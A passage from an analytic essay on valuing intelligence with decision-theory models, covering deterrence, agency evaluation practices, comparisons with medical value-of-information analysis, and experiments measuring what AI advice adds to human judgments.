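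These figures apply to a weak state that refuses inspection. It can avoid an attack by opening its facilities, but it then loses some secrecy and prestige. Better disruption makes it more willing to open them. It would do better to give up disruption altogether, but only if it could convince the strong state that it had.

### The value of being known to watch

A warning can deter an attack by prompting preparations, but a source can also deter without issuing one, if the enemy knows it exists.

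Suppose the enemy learns about the commander's original informant, who has an 80 percent hit rate and a 10 percent false-alarm rate, and responds by attacking on 5 percent of nights instead of 10 percent. Her expected cost falls to 3.7 a night. Without the informant it was 10, so he is now worth 6.3 a night, up from 4.6 when he was secret. The drop in attacks accounts for 5 of the 6.3, and his warnings account for the other 1.3.

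Anyone judging the person who gives the warnings by his reports would think he had become worse at his job, although he has become more valuable. Over 1,000 nights he used to give 80 correct warnings, and now he gives 40, with slightly more false alarms. Matching intelligence records to results, as the consultants did for the raids in Iraq, would miss most of what he contributes.

This kind of deterrence also has a limit. If attacks became rarer than about 3 percent of nights, the chance of an attack after a warning would fall below 20 percent, and the commander would save money by ignoring the informant. Once the enemy realised she was ignoring the informant, he could start attacking again. To push the rate lower, she would have to commit to ordering an alert at every warning, including those not worth acting on individually.

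The deterrent effect of intelligence depends on how accurate the enemy believes it is, which may differ from its true accuracy. In the model of Biran and colleagues, only the strong state knows how accurate its intelligence is, and the weak state has to estimate it. The weak state builds a bomb with low probability if it expects accurate intelligence and with high probability if it expects poor intelligence. A state with mediocre intelligence can therefore benefit from a reputation for good intelligence, while an excellent system has no deterrent effect if the enemy does not suspect it.

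A weak state can even benefit from overestimating the strong state's intelligence system. If the system is poor and the weak state knows it, the weak state may build aggressively and provoke an attack, whereas if it overrates the system, it may hold back and be left alone. Biran and colleagues also discuss the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro had explained in a similar way. In that account, Iraq could not commit to remaining without nuclear weapons, and the United States could not be sure that Iraq had none. More capable intelligence would have deterred Iraq from trying to acquire them and removed the reason for a preventive war.

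Correct intelligence does not always protect an innocent state, however. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder*, studied a version in which both sides know how accurate the intelligence is. They found that less accurate intelligence makes the strong state more eager to attack. They also found that, even when both sides act rationally, the strong state can attack a weak state that has built nothing but refuses inspection. This can happen even when the intelligence correctly reports that nothing was built, because the strong state cannot trust the report enough to hold back.

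All this assumes that the weak state wants to avoid an attack. In *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (2018), Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser add a government that has no bomb but wants to provoke an attack, because an unjustified attack would win it support at home and abroad. Such a government gains from looking guilty, so it has a reason to refuse inspections and to raise the false-alarm rate. A strong state that advertises how closely it is watching would deter an ordinary rival, but it would also show a provocateur where to act suspiciously.

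## Why intelligence agencies rarely use these models

An enemy who reacts makes decision value harder to calculate. Agencies could still use rough figures to compare their sources, but they rarely do. The usual explanations describe real difficulties, but people have found ways around most of them at least once.

### What agencies do instead

US agencies routinely grade their reports on tradecraft, using a procedure that Riehle describes. Each year a group in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence draws a random sample of reports from across the agencies. Two graders separately score each report from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on every tradecraft standard except accuracy, which they omit because it is so hard to determine. They then agree on a common score, and a third grader reviews it. The group sends Congress a summary.

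The Defense Intelligence Agency has run a similar process since about 2008. Every six months a board picks reports at random and has two analysts from another division score each one. The analysts may know little about the report's subject, and they don't need to know what choice its reader faced. A report could therefore score 3 on every standard and have no decision value.

Agencies have also occasionally checked accuracy. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of Communist intentions and judged 25 correct, 3 wrong and 8 "not yet proved incorrect". The reviewers noted that the committee had also missed the Berlin blockade and the North Korean invasion of the South, which a count of written judgments would leave out. More recently, the US graders have tested accuracy when an agency asked. Their 2016 report found that 87 percent of the agencies' judgments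 about the future tested accurate, compared with 56 percent for the Office of Naval Intelligence. It classed 45 percent of the judgments as unclear.

In 1955, the CIA began listing each quarter the estimates that had been used in policy papers, which is the most systematic record of influence that Riehle describes. Agencies now rely on feedback forms that few readers return, yearly surveys, and officers who brief senior officials and pass on their reactions. In the 2015 survey, consumers generally rated the agencies' reports well, but only 15 percent of respondents had seen one from the Office of Naval Intelligence. In 2025, Riehle advised agencies to keep using all three tests because they can learn from each, but he did not suggest calculating what a report was worth.

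### What consumers leave unsaid

A decision-value model requires information about the consumer's options and how much each outcome matters, which consumers seldom volunteer. Riehle says that in the yearly interviews, officials can sometimes point to a report that helped, but often speak only in general terms because no single report stands out. Officials comment most often when they are dissatisfied, so analysts are more likely to learn that a report did not matter than that it did.

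Outsiders have had trouble checking whether the agencies try to find out what their intelligence is worth to decision-makers. In 1993 a government-wide review ordered by President Clinton recommended that the agencies continuously track their customers' needs. When Congress's auditors followed up on the recommendation, the Director of Central Intelligence refused to give them documents, saying that only certain congressional committees oversee intelligence.

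The lack of an official's account of how he made his last decision is less of an obstacle than it seems, because analysts calculate the value of information before it arrives. For example, analysts who valued warnings of a Soviet missile in 1974 assigned probabilities to what the Pentagon might do.

The difficulty also shrinks when collectors and consumers work closely together. Drawing on one member's experience with an intelligence agency and special operations forces between 2004 and 2015, Tingstad and colleagues describe how some mission teams reasoned about the value of information without putting numbers on it. The teams grouped related targets into "threads" and kept reassessing how much further collection would advance each one. They favoured threads close to a decision, such as whether to strike. An important target might get no aircraft for a while if the team expected to learn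 little about it.

It is hard to get officials to say how bad a missed attack is compared with a false alarm. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers point out in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that few politicians want to be caught accepting any risk of missing a radiological bomb attack on an American city. Taken literally, refusing any such risk requires infinite tolerance for false alarms.

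If the base commander could accept no missed attacks, her threshold would be zero and she would have to order an alert every night. An informant who could miss an attack would then be worth nothing to her. Yet officials who say they will tolerate no risk still pay for fallible intelligence, so zero can't be the threshold they really use.

Tetlock and Mellers suggest that agencies should score their forecasts under several weightings of misses and false alarms, and leave politicians to argue about which is right. Agencies could present decision value the same way. If an attack causes a loss of 100, the commander's informant is worth the following amounts at different thresholds.

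| Threshold for an alert | Worth of the informant per night |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 5% | 2.15 |
| 10% | 6.3 |
| 20% | 4.6 |
| 40% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0 |

An official could read the row that matched his own view without telling anyone which row it was.

### What requests and databases leave out

Units that ask for intelligence usually name the equipment they want instead of the problem they want to solve. Whitlock and Strickland found that these requests also reflect what people think the equipment can do. Before drone video was common, the official requirements for moving images called for large numbers of very short clips. Once units had drones, they often watched fewer places for much longer, so an analyst who had estimated the value of the short clips would have valued the wrong product.

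Headquarters staff also hesitate to ask what a request is for once a senior commander has approved it, because asking looks like a challenge to his authority.

Tingstad and colleagues found a similar gap in the Air Force's planning software. The software linked each collection task to a general requirement but did not record how the task would help to meet it, and it showed priority only as a position in a list. Someone diverting a drone to a new target could therefore see which task would be dropped, but not how much dropping it would hurt the campaign.

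Records of completed flights were little better. One organisation told the team that documenting one month of flights had taken 300 hours of work and still left the outcome of many unknown. Staff entered most of the data by hand. The most comprehensive database left out flight paths and planned flights that never took off, and its users struggled to extract the written summaries of what each mission had seen.

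Poor records are an obstacle, but they can't explain much on their own. Three hundred hours is less than two months' work for one person, and the enterprise has thousands of staff and billions of dollars of equipment. Whitlock and Strickland's teams had to clean up messy records too, but could deliver initial results in 60 to 90 days. The 1974 team managed without a database. Air Force rules already assign staff to assess how well collection has served operations, but those staff are under pressure to plan the next three days of flights. The databases are probably poor because few people with authority have kept asking questions that better records would help answer.

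Tingstad and colleagues proposed recording the purpose of each flight at five levels of detail. At the most detailed level, a purpose might be to find out the type and speed of an incoming threat, and an analyst can answer yes or no when asked whether the flight achieved it. These records would be a useful start, but someone would still have to judge whether the purpose was worth pursuing.

### Numbers and blame

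Whitlock and Strickland say that most intelligence officers are not scientists or engineers and are not entirely comfortable with quantitative data. Some senior officers argue that intelligence is an art whose value nobody can properly measure. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, report similar resistance to scoring forecasts. Analysts told them that scoring was impossible or undesirable, partly because people rarely know whether an analysis influenced policy. That is an even bigger problem for measuring decision value.

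Lehner and colleagues showed that the accuracy of forecasts expressed in words can be scored. For forecasts in ten documents, including the published judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates, they averaged several readers' estimates of the probability the wording implied. Experts who had not seen the forecasts then judged whether 144 of the events had happened. Of the 34 events that readers put at about 80 percent, 28 (82 percent) had happened, as had 7 of the 15 put at 60 percent. Eight of the ten documents came from commercial publishers, so the results are weak evidence of the agencies' own accuracy.

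Tetlock and Mellers think agencies avoid numbers mainly because numbers make them easier to blame. Critics demand more warnings after a missed attack and fewer after a false alarm, a pattern Tetlock and Mellers call "accountability ping-pong". An agency can satisfy these critics by changing how readily it warns, without getting any better at telling danger from safety.

The standard model of signal detection makes the effect on the commander's informant easy to calculate if his skill stays the same and only his readiness to warn changes.

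| Informant | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Worth per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone blames him | 80% | 10% | 4.6 |
| After blame for a missed attack | 95% | 30% | 2.2 |
| After blame for a false alarm | 53% | 2% | 3.9 |

Both reactions make him less useful to her. An agency that expects this treatment has good reason to write vaguely, because vague forecasts are harder to criticize.

A decision-value model could protect analysts from some of this blame. If officials agreed in advance how to weigh a miss against a false alarm, an agency could show that a warning was justified even though no attack came. But the officials would then be on record as accepting the trade-off, and would share the blame when an attack was missed. Tetlock and Mellers concede that farsighted politicians might prefer to keep the blame game. This seems to be the most persuasive explanation for why the models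 are rare, because it accounts for the silence of both agencies and officials. It is also hard to test, since nobody would give it as a reason.

Tetlock and Mellers still think reform is a good bet. Suppose, using invented figures, that a scoring programme costs $10 million a year and a major intelligence failure costs $10 billion. The programme would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such a failure by a tenth of a percentage point. But Tetlock and Mellers stress that nobody knows how much more accurate the agencies could become, so the size of the benefit is a guess.

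There are also reasonable arguments for judging analysts by their methods instead of their results. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) present the case for each approach in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Holding analysts responsible for events outside their control is unfair and may encourage them to hide in a consensus. People also manipulate results to meet targets. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings had risen since the previous year, some changed the timing of shipments and paid for services before receiving them. This kept earnings growing steadily but cost the company money.

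Managers of analysts could raise an accuracy score by adding easy questions, and could raise a decision-value score by claiming credit for choices the consumer had already made. This risk is a strong reason not to tie pay or promotion to decision value. It is a weaker reason not to use decision value to compare two sensors, although the sensors' owners would be similarly tempted to exaggerate.

### Programmes and their defenders

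Large programmes gather supporters in government, industry and the field. Whitlock and Strickland write that programmes with established funding "accumulate fierce constituencies", and that some experienced officials object to any assessment, whatever its method. Staff officers learn to see a good meeting as one without disagreement, which makes it hard to report that an expensive radar has contributed little.

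Their own studies show that such opposition can be overcome. They ranked the moving-vehicle radar well below drone video, but the Pentagon kept commissioning assessments. The sponsors, including General Cartwright, expected conflict and were prepared to deflect complaints. A study without a sponsor as senior as Cartwright might not have survived.

But resistance from people defending their programmes can't be the whole explanation, because evaluations that threaten nobody also lapse. In 2011–12 Riehle, who managed counterintelligence analysis for the Defense Department, revived its grading of reports. The graders assessed tradecraft, reported only combined results and put no programme's budget at risk, yet the work did not last long after he left. Evaluation of any kind seems to need a senior person who wants it, which makes it hard to sustain when people in senior posts change jobs.

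### Outcomes that nobody can list

Besides these practical obstacles, there is an objection in principle. To calculate an expected value, an analyst needs a complete list of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to 100 percent. Economists of the Austrian school, which stresses how little planners can know, doubt that anyone can write such a list for an important decision. Israel Kirzner distinguished information that people know they lack, and can spend resources looking for, from knowledge that they don't know they lack. A value-of-information model can estimate the value of searching only for things that somebody has already thought of.

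The case of Clyde Conrad, an American sergeant who spied for Hungary, shows where the objection applies. In the late 1970s, the CIA's sources behind the Iron Curtain began to report that the Hungarians had an agent inside the US Army. Until then, Army planners had little reason to include such a spy in a list of threats. Investigators could then infer that he was probably a sergeant, because officers did not stay in Germany long enough, and that he might have Hungarian relatives. Between 25,000 and 30,000 soldiers had held posts with access to the right kind of documents. A model could have helped investigators decide which files to check first, but it couldn't have estimated the value of the original tip before anyone suspected a spy.

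Many surprises don't fit this description. In 2021 China tested a hypersonic missile that reportedly surprised US intelligence. American analysts knew such weapons were possible but apparently did not expect China to have one so soon. They had considered the outcome but gave it too low a probability. A model can represent that kind of error, and a record of forecasts can reveal it.

An analyst could add a "something else" branch to the list, but he couldn't give it a value without knowing which action would help if it happened. The economist G. L. S. Shackle objected to the probabilities themselves. Someone who gives rain a probability of 50 percent has only 50 percent left for sun, fog, snow and hail together, even if he thinks each is just as possible as rain. Shackle proposed asking how surprised a person would be by each outcome, since any number of outcomes can be completely unsurprising.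 This is a sensible way to list things to watch for, but degrees of surprise can't be averaged, so they wouldn't help the commander decide whether an alert is worth 20.

The practical reply is that people who set budgets put a value on unlisted outcomes anyway. Suppose the commander can afford either her informant, who is worth 4.6 a night, or a roving patrol at the same price. The patrol is worth only 3 against the attacks on her list, but it might also notice something that nobody has thought of. If she chooses the patrol, she is treating unlisted discoveries as worth at least 1.6 a night. If each discovery would save her 80, the patrol would need to make one about every 50 nights. She can't calculate the true rate, but she can check how often past patrols found something unexpected and judge whether one in 50 nights is believable.

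These calculations can be useful even when they are inaccurate. Whitlock and Strickland put US intelligence spending at roughly $80 billion a year and say that, without data, the most senior official in the room often decides what a system is worth. The value implied by that decision may reflect last year's budget or a contractor's connections, and there is no market to correct it, as Tingstad and colleagues point out for airborne surveillance. A calculation that leaves out unknown threats can at least show officials how much they are relying on those threats to justify a system. It can also mislead them if they forget the omission, because it will favour narrow sources that watch for listed threats over broad ones that might find something new.

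### Why medicine is different

Health economists use value-of-information analysis to advise public bodies on which clinical trials to fund. The formula is the same as the commander's. Suppose a new drug has a 60 percent chance of being better than the old one by £1,000 a patient, after allowing for its price, and a 40 percent chance of being worse by the same amount. Without further research, doctors should use the new drug, for an expected gain of £200 a patient. If they could find out which drug was better, they would switch only if it was the new one, and the expected gain would be £600. Perfect information is worth the difference, £400 a patient.

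If 10,000 people a year will need treatment for the next five years, perfect information is worth up to £20 million. If the trial takes two years to report, only 30,000 patients can benefit and the limit falls to £12 million. A trial that costs £15 million would then not be worth funding for these patients, however well designed.

Several conditions make this easier than pricing a warning. The first is an agreed measure of outcomes. Health economists count quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. For most of its history, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to pay for has treated about £20,000 to £30,000 as a reasonable price for one. At £20,000, the £1,000 in the example is worth about 18 days in full health. People dispute that price, but it is public, and an economist can use it without asking a minister what he would pay to avoid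 a death. Intelligence agencies have no published price for deterring a war or for a civilian killed by mistake.

These models suit medicine better than intelligence partly because medical decisions repeat. The same choice between two drugs comes up for thousands of patients, so a small gain for each can justify an expensive trial, and the trial can include enough patients to measure the difference. The choice of how to respond to a new Soviet missile came up only once. Doctors also choose from a short list of treatments, while a model of a national decision soon needs more estimates than analysts can supply. An enemy may also learn that it is being watched and change its behaviour to mislead analysts, which a tumour cannot do.

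Medicine has had similar problems with judgment and records. Lehner and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who were 80 percent sure that a patient had pneumonia were right only about 18 percent of the time. Tingstad and colleagues examined Kaiser Permanente, an American health-care provider that condenses hundreds of performance measures into a few for its managers. Its staff still entered data in different ways, and some managers struggled to connect the numbers with what they ought to improve. Distrust of numbers and poor databases therefore can't explain the difference between the two fields. The clearer differences are that medicine has an agreed price, faces the same choice repeatedly and studies a passive subject.

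Some intelligence work comes close to meeting these conditions. In Iraq, special operations forces carried out thousands of raids, and patrols searched the same roads for bombs every day. Commanders could agree on rough values for a successful raid, a mistaken raid and a civilian death more easily than a cabinet could agree on the value of preventing a war. The enemy adapted, but slowly enough that one month's records were of some use the next. An agency that wanted to try decision-value models would do best to start with choices like these and leave one-off warnings of major events, such as wars, until last.

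## Measuring what AI output adds to a human decision

Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) as an adviser have some of medicine's advantages over intelligence work. They can give hundreds of people the same choice and pick questions with known answers. The value-of-information formula applies to an AI's output because that output is a source of information. But the person who receives it usually knows something already, and a measurement has to allow for that.

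### The ideal decision-maker

Suppose the base commander has a duty officer who reads the day's reports and warns her as accurately as her informant does, with 80 percent hits and 10 percent false alarms. His warnings are worth 4.6 a night. If she also gets an AI tool with the same record, the value it adds depends on whether it makes its mistakes on the same nights as he does.

| The AI's mistakes | Worth of both together | What the AI adds |
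|---|---|---|
| The same as the officer's | 4.6 | 0 |
| Independent of the officer's | 4.94 | 0.34 |
| The same false alarms, but it never misses an attack that he misses | 6.2 | 1.6 |

In the last case, sending an alert whenever either of them warns would catch every attack. All three tools would get the same score on an accuracy test.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) offer a general way to calculate the last column in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (which has also appeared as *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*). Their benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each outcome occurs and how often each signal accompanies it. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem and always picks the best option given those beliefs.

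To separate what a person already had from what the AI adds, they treat the person's own decisions as a signal. The ideal decision-maker first sees only those decisions and does as well as anyone could with them. She then sees the AI's output too, and the improvement is what the AI adds:

Added value = R(D, V) − R(D)

Here *D* is the person's decisions, *V* is the AI's output and *R* is the ideal decision-maker's expected result with those signals. The measure assumes that any information a person uses shows up in his decisions. If the duty officer has already taken account of everything the AI found, his warnings will reflect it and the AI will add nothing. A low figure can therefore mean either that the AI's output is irrelevant or that the person has already used the same information. Swapping *D* and *V* gives the value the person adds to the AI.

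Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Guo and colleagues estimate them from past cases. One statistical model learns to predict the outcome from the person's decisions alone, and another from those decisions and the AI's output. For each case, they find the best action under each prediction and compare the results. The method requires a record of what the person decided before seeing the AI's output, and a known outcome for every case.

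If one AI adds at least as much as another at every decision threshold, it is better for everyone in Blackwell's sense, even if they disagree about how serious each kind of error is. An agency could therefore compare two tools without asking an official how bad a missed attack would be, although often neither tool will be better at every threshold.

### How much of the value people use

The value an ideal decision-maker gets from information is an upper limit, and real people can fall far below it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or fake. The AI's predictions carried about 65 percent of the value of all the available information, and people's own judgments carried about 15 percent. People's judgments carried only about 30 percent after they saw the AI's predictions.

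A reanalysis covered 34,783 predictions by 1,088 people on four tasks, including spotting sarcasm. Depending on the task, people captured at most 12 to 37 percent of the improvement that an ideal decision-maker could have gained from the AI's advice.

Their own experiment tested whether the measure could predict which of two AIs would help people more. They recruited 421 Americans online to guess the sale prices of 12 houses from six features, then revise each guess after seeing an AI's estimate. They disguised two of the features to make them hard to understand. One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four undisguised ones. They added noise to the first AI's data so that both AIs' estimates were off by about 14 percent on average. By their measure, the first AI added 4.6 percentage points of accuracy to people's own guesses and the second added 2.0.

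The first AI did help people more, but only slightly. It cut their average error by 6.2 points and the second by 6.0, and the margins of error overlap. (Both cuts are larger than the ideal figures because the ideal decision-maker starts by correcting the consistent errors in people's guesses, which leaves her less to gain.)

Some participants also saw highlights on the features that gave the AI information people tended to lack. With the highlights, the first AI cut the error by 6.9 points and the second by 5.3. Without them, the published averages imply cuts of about 5.9 and 6.3. The first AI had more to add, but it seems to have helped people more than the second only when the highlights showed them where to find the new information.

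The 1974 missile study distinguished what a source could be worth from what it was worth to the officials in office. AI tools raise a similar problem. A supplier can quote the first figure, but a buyer also needs the second, which requires an experiment with the people who will use the tool.

### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

Comparing people's decisions with and without an AI tool measures the tool's decision value. Khosravi and Huo (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* that an organisation should also compare people using AI with the AI working alone, and keep the combination only if it beats either one alone. In six clinical settings they reanalysed, clinicians using AI did better than clinicians without it but worse than the AI alone.

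Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a randomised experiment that allows both comparisons. About 2,000 Americans judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements, in random order. The AI, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each statement was true. People could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

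| Who judged the statements | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people alone | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its estimate | 74.9% |

Seeing the AI's estimate raised people's scores by about 3.5 points, but people who saw it still scored one point lower than the AI alone. People were useful when the AI was unsure. In an earlier round with 1,501 people, they judged 62 percent of the statements correctly when the AI gave a probability of 50 percent. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to copy its answer.

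Most of the loss came from people trusting their own judgment too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. An earlier study found instead that radiologists distrusted the AI. Training people to trust an AI more might therefore help one profession and do little for another.

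These percentages measure decision value only if calling a false statement true is as bad as calling a true one false. The commander, who loses four times as much from a missed attack as from a false alarm, would need different scores.

Agarwal and colleagues also projected results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. On its own, it judged 86.4 percent of statements correctly. They predict that people who saw its estimates would judge 83.0 percent correctly. The best division of labour would leave about 14 percent of the statements to people and get 86.7 percent right overall. These projections assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old model's.

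In a second experiment, people had to question the AI themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a web search.

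When given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, less often than the group without the models. They chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent, about as often as that group. The models therefore added no measurable value to people's choice of action.

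The transcripts show where value was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69 percent of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely. When a model did make a correct suggestion, people often left it out of their answers. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

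People working with an AI sometimes do better than either would alone. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives their main figures in standard deviations, a common scale for comparing studies. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner was better alone. Pairs did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was the stronger partner, and better than the person by 0.46 when the person was stronger. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the overall loss against the better partner disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023, and pairs tended to lose on decisions but gain when creating content.

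Forecasting is closer to what intelligence analysts do. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had 78 people in California forecast real events in economics, business and international relations, some with AI and some without. Their score was the average squared gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 25.

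Lower scores are better. People without AI scored 14.7, people with AI averaged about 13.6, only slightly better, and the AIs alone averaged 5.5. Of the 42 people with AI, 24 mostly adopted its answer and scored 10.4. Nine used it to check a guess they had already made and scored 31.7, worse than if they had answered 50 percent every time. The other nine debated the question with it and scored 3.8.

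Ming calls the study a pilot and does not report assigning people at random. She sorted the AI users into the three styles afterwards, and those who argued with the AI were already more curious and open to other views. We therefore can't conclude from the scores that teaching people to argue with an AI would make them better forecasters.

### When better work doesn't visibly improve results

All these studies measure only whether an answer was right, but a trial in Kenya also followed what happened to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to see patients with or without AI advice. Clinical officers have three years' training and often work without a doctor. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients.

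Experts judged that the officers with AI wrote better notes and made better diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of their patients, compared with 2.0 percent of the other officers' patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the AI prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients. The effect could plausibly be between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000. To detect modest effects on rarer outcomes such as death, they would have needed more than 100,000 patients.

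The trial did not prove statistically that the AI benefited patients, but a decision analyst would also consider its cost, which was about four cents a patient. If the AI prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, as estimated, preventing one costs about $8, excluding setup. The clinics might reasonably keep the tool at that price despite the uncertain benefit. The same reasoning could justify a cheap AI tool for analysts before anyone could prove that it improved decisions, as long as it did no harm.

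### What agencies have said about their tools

American intelligence agencies are adopting AI quickly, and their officials have named several measurable benefits, including time saved. The National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do tasks that take days or weeks "much faster", according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

Defense One (2026) reported that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, edit for clarity and check drafts against tradecraft standards. The CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, so it could also count such reports. If an AI checks every draft against the standards, tradecraft grades should rise whether or not the judgments improve, and the grades would then be weaker evidence about the analysts.

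CIO Dive describes human oversight and feedback as ways to keep AI from making work less accurate. It also reports that Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's director of AI, is concerned about drift, which happens when a model's performance changes because the world no longer resembles its training data.

These benefits are not the same as better decisions, though the agencies may measure decisions in private. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, a RAND report by Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, recommends choosing measures that reflect success in the way people will use a system, and repeating the evaluation regularly. Officials have pushed for faster adoption. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is writing standards meant to speed it up, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).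 The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has promised to take "smart risks" and then "course correct" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). To correct course, the agency will need a measure that shows when a tool is making decisions worse.

Once every analyst uses AI, an agency can no longer see what they would have written without it. Khosravi and Huo suggest repeating a random sample of tasks with the person alone and another sample with the AI alone. If a task had a one-in-five chance of being repeated, its result counts five times, to stand in for the tasks that nobody repeated. Their method is more likely to repeat a task when its result is hard to predict, and less likely when repeating it is expensive. Other things equal, a task that costs four times as much to repeat is half as likely to be repeated.

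Even so, an agency would need many questions with known answers. It would take about 2,800 judgments with AI and 2,800 without to reliably detect a gain like the one in the fact-checking experiment, from 68.9 to 72.3 percent. The Canadian division whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes scored produced 1,514 usable forecasts in nearly seven years, so it would need about 25 years to produce enough. Giving both groups the same questions would reduce the number of judgments needed. Old questions are unsuitable because a model may have learned the answers in training, which is one reason Ming used events that had not yet happened.

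### When a faster answer is worth more

According to an article in The Cipher Brief, Kent considered usefulness to the decision-maker a key test of an assessment and saw lateness as a failing. A faster answer is worth more only if it can change a decision that the slower one would have arrived too late to affect.

Suppose the commander's informant sends his warnings in a foreign language, at random times between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. The commander must order an alert by 8 p.m. or not at all. The value of his warnings depends on how long the staff take to translate and check them.

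| Time to process a warning | Warnings that arrive in time | Worth per night |
|---|---|---|
| 14 hours | None | 0 |
| 8 hours | Half | 2.3 |
| 2 hours | All | 4.6 |
| 2 minutes | All | 4.6 |

An AI that cuts the time from eight hours to two doubles the value of the informant. A further cut from two hours to two minutes is a sixtyfold speedup but adds nothing to her decision. It would still save staff time, which is worth the wages or whatever else the staff could do with those hours.

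Faster analysis can also make waiting worthwhile. In the Abbottabad compound example, when there was something to learn and a 20 percent chance that the occupants would leave within the month, waiting was worth 36 and an immediate raid 40. If the month's delay came from analysis that AI could do in a day, the chance of losing them would fall below 1 percent. Waiting would then be worth about 44.7, so the president should wait, and the speed would be worth 4.7, the gain over an immediate raid. If there was little to learn, the speed would be worth nothing.

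A faster tool can be worth less than a slower one if it makes more mistakes. Suppose the AI gets every warning to the commander in time but misreads harmless messages, raising the false-alarm rate from 10 to 25 percent. The warnings are then worth 1.9 a night, less than the 2.3 she got from staff who took eight hours and delivered half their warnings too late.

The mistakes may take longer to appear than the time savings. Edmondson, an analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay in the CIA's journal, that systems that reward speed can gradually make deep understanding harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely causes immediate errors. If he is right, an agency that timed its analysts during their first year with a new tool would record the gain in speed but miss most of the damage.

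## Whether decision value can stand in for correctness

In the experiments with AI advisers, researchers either knew the right answers or could see what happened to the patients. Intelligence agencies mostly want help with questions that nobody can answer yet, and some that nobody will ever answer. An agency might therefore hope to judge an AI by how much it improves decisions instead of by whether its answers are correct.

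Decision value can't stand in for correctness, because correctness is one of the inputs to the value-of-information formula. An agency can ask the consumer about her options and priorities and count the source's messages. But to use the formula, it must also know the chance of an attack after a warning, which is how often the warnings are right.

### Late answers, borrowed records and answers nobody can check

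How much of the formula an agency can fill in depends on whether it can ever check the answers, and when.

| When the agency can check | Example | What it can fill in | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Will this government fall within a year? | Everything, after a year | The error rates until then |
| Only on similar past questions | Is this building, which no inspector will visit, a missile factory? | Options, stakes, and error rates for buildings that inspectors did visit | That the error rates are the same for this building |
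| Never | What did a foreign leader privately intend? | Options, stakes, and how often the AI gives each answer | How often the AI is right |

Late checking is the easiest case, and Mandel and Barnes scored the Canadian forecasts this way. It works less well for AI than for a division of analysts because developers release new models every few months. An agency that waits a year to score a model's forecasts may learn the error rates of a model it has already replaced.

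Error rates from similar questions are available at once, but they may not apply to the current question. An enemy may hide this factory better than the ones inspectors visited, and the model's training data may have included the answers to the earlier questions.

If nobody can ever check the answers, the agency has only a judgment about how far to trust the AI.

### An AI that may be a dud

Suppose the base commander replaces her informant with an AI. It may be as good as he was, with an 80 percent hit rate and a 10 percent false-alarm rate, or it may be a dud whose warnings are unrelated to attacks. A good one warns on 17 percent of nights. Suppose a dud does too, so she can't tell them apart by counting warnings.

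If the AI is good, acting on its warnings saves her 4.6 a night. If it is a dud, she spends an average of 3.4 a night on alerts and prevents losses of only 1.7, because the alerts coincide with attacks only by chance, so she is 1.7 worse off. At even odds, the warnings are worth 1.45 a night, the average of 4.6 and −1.7.

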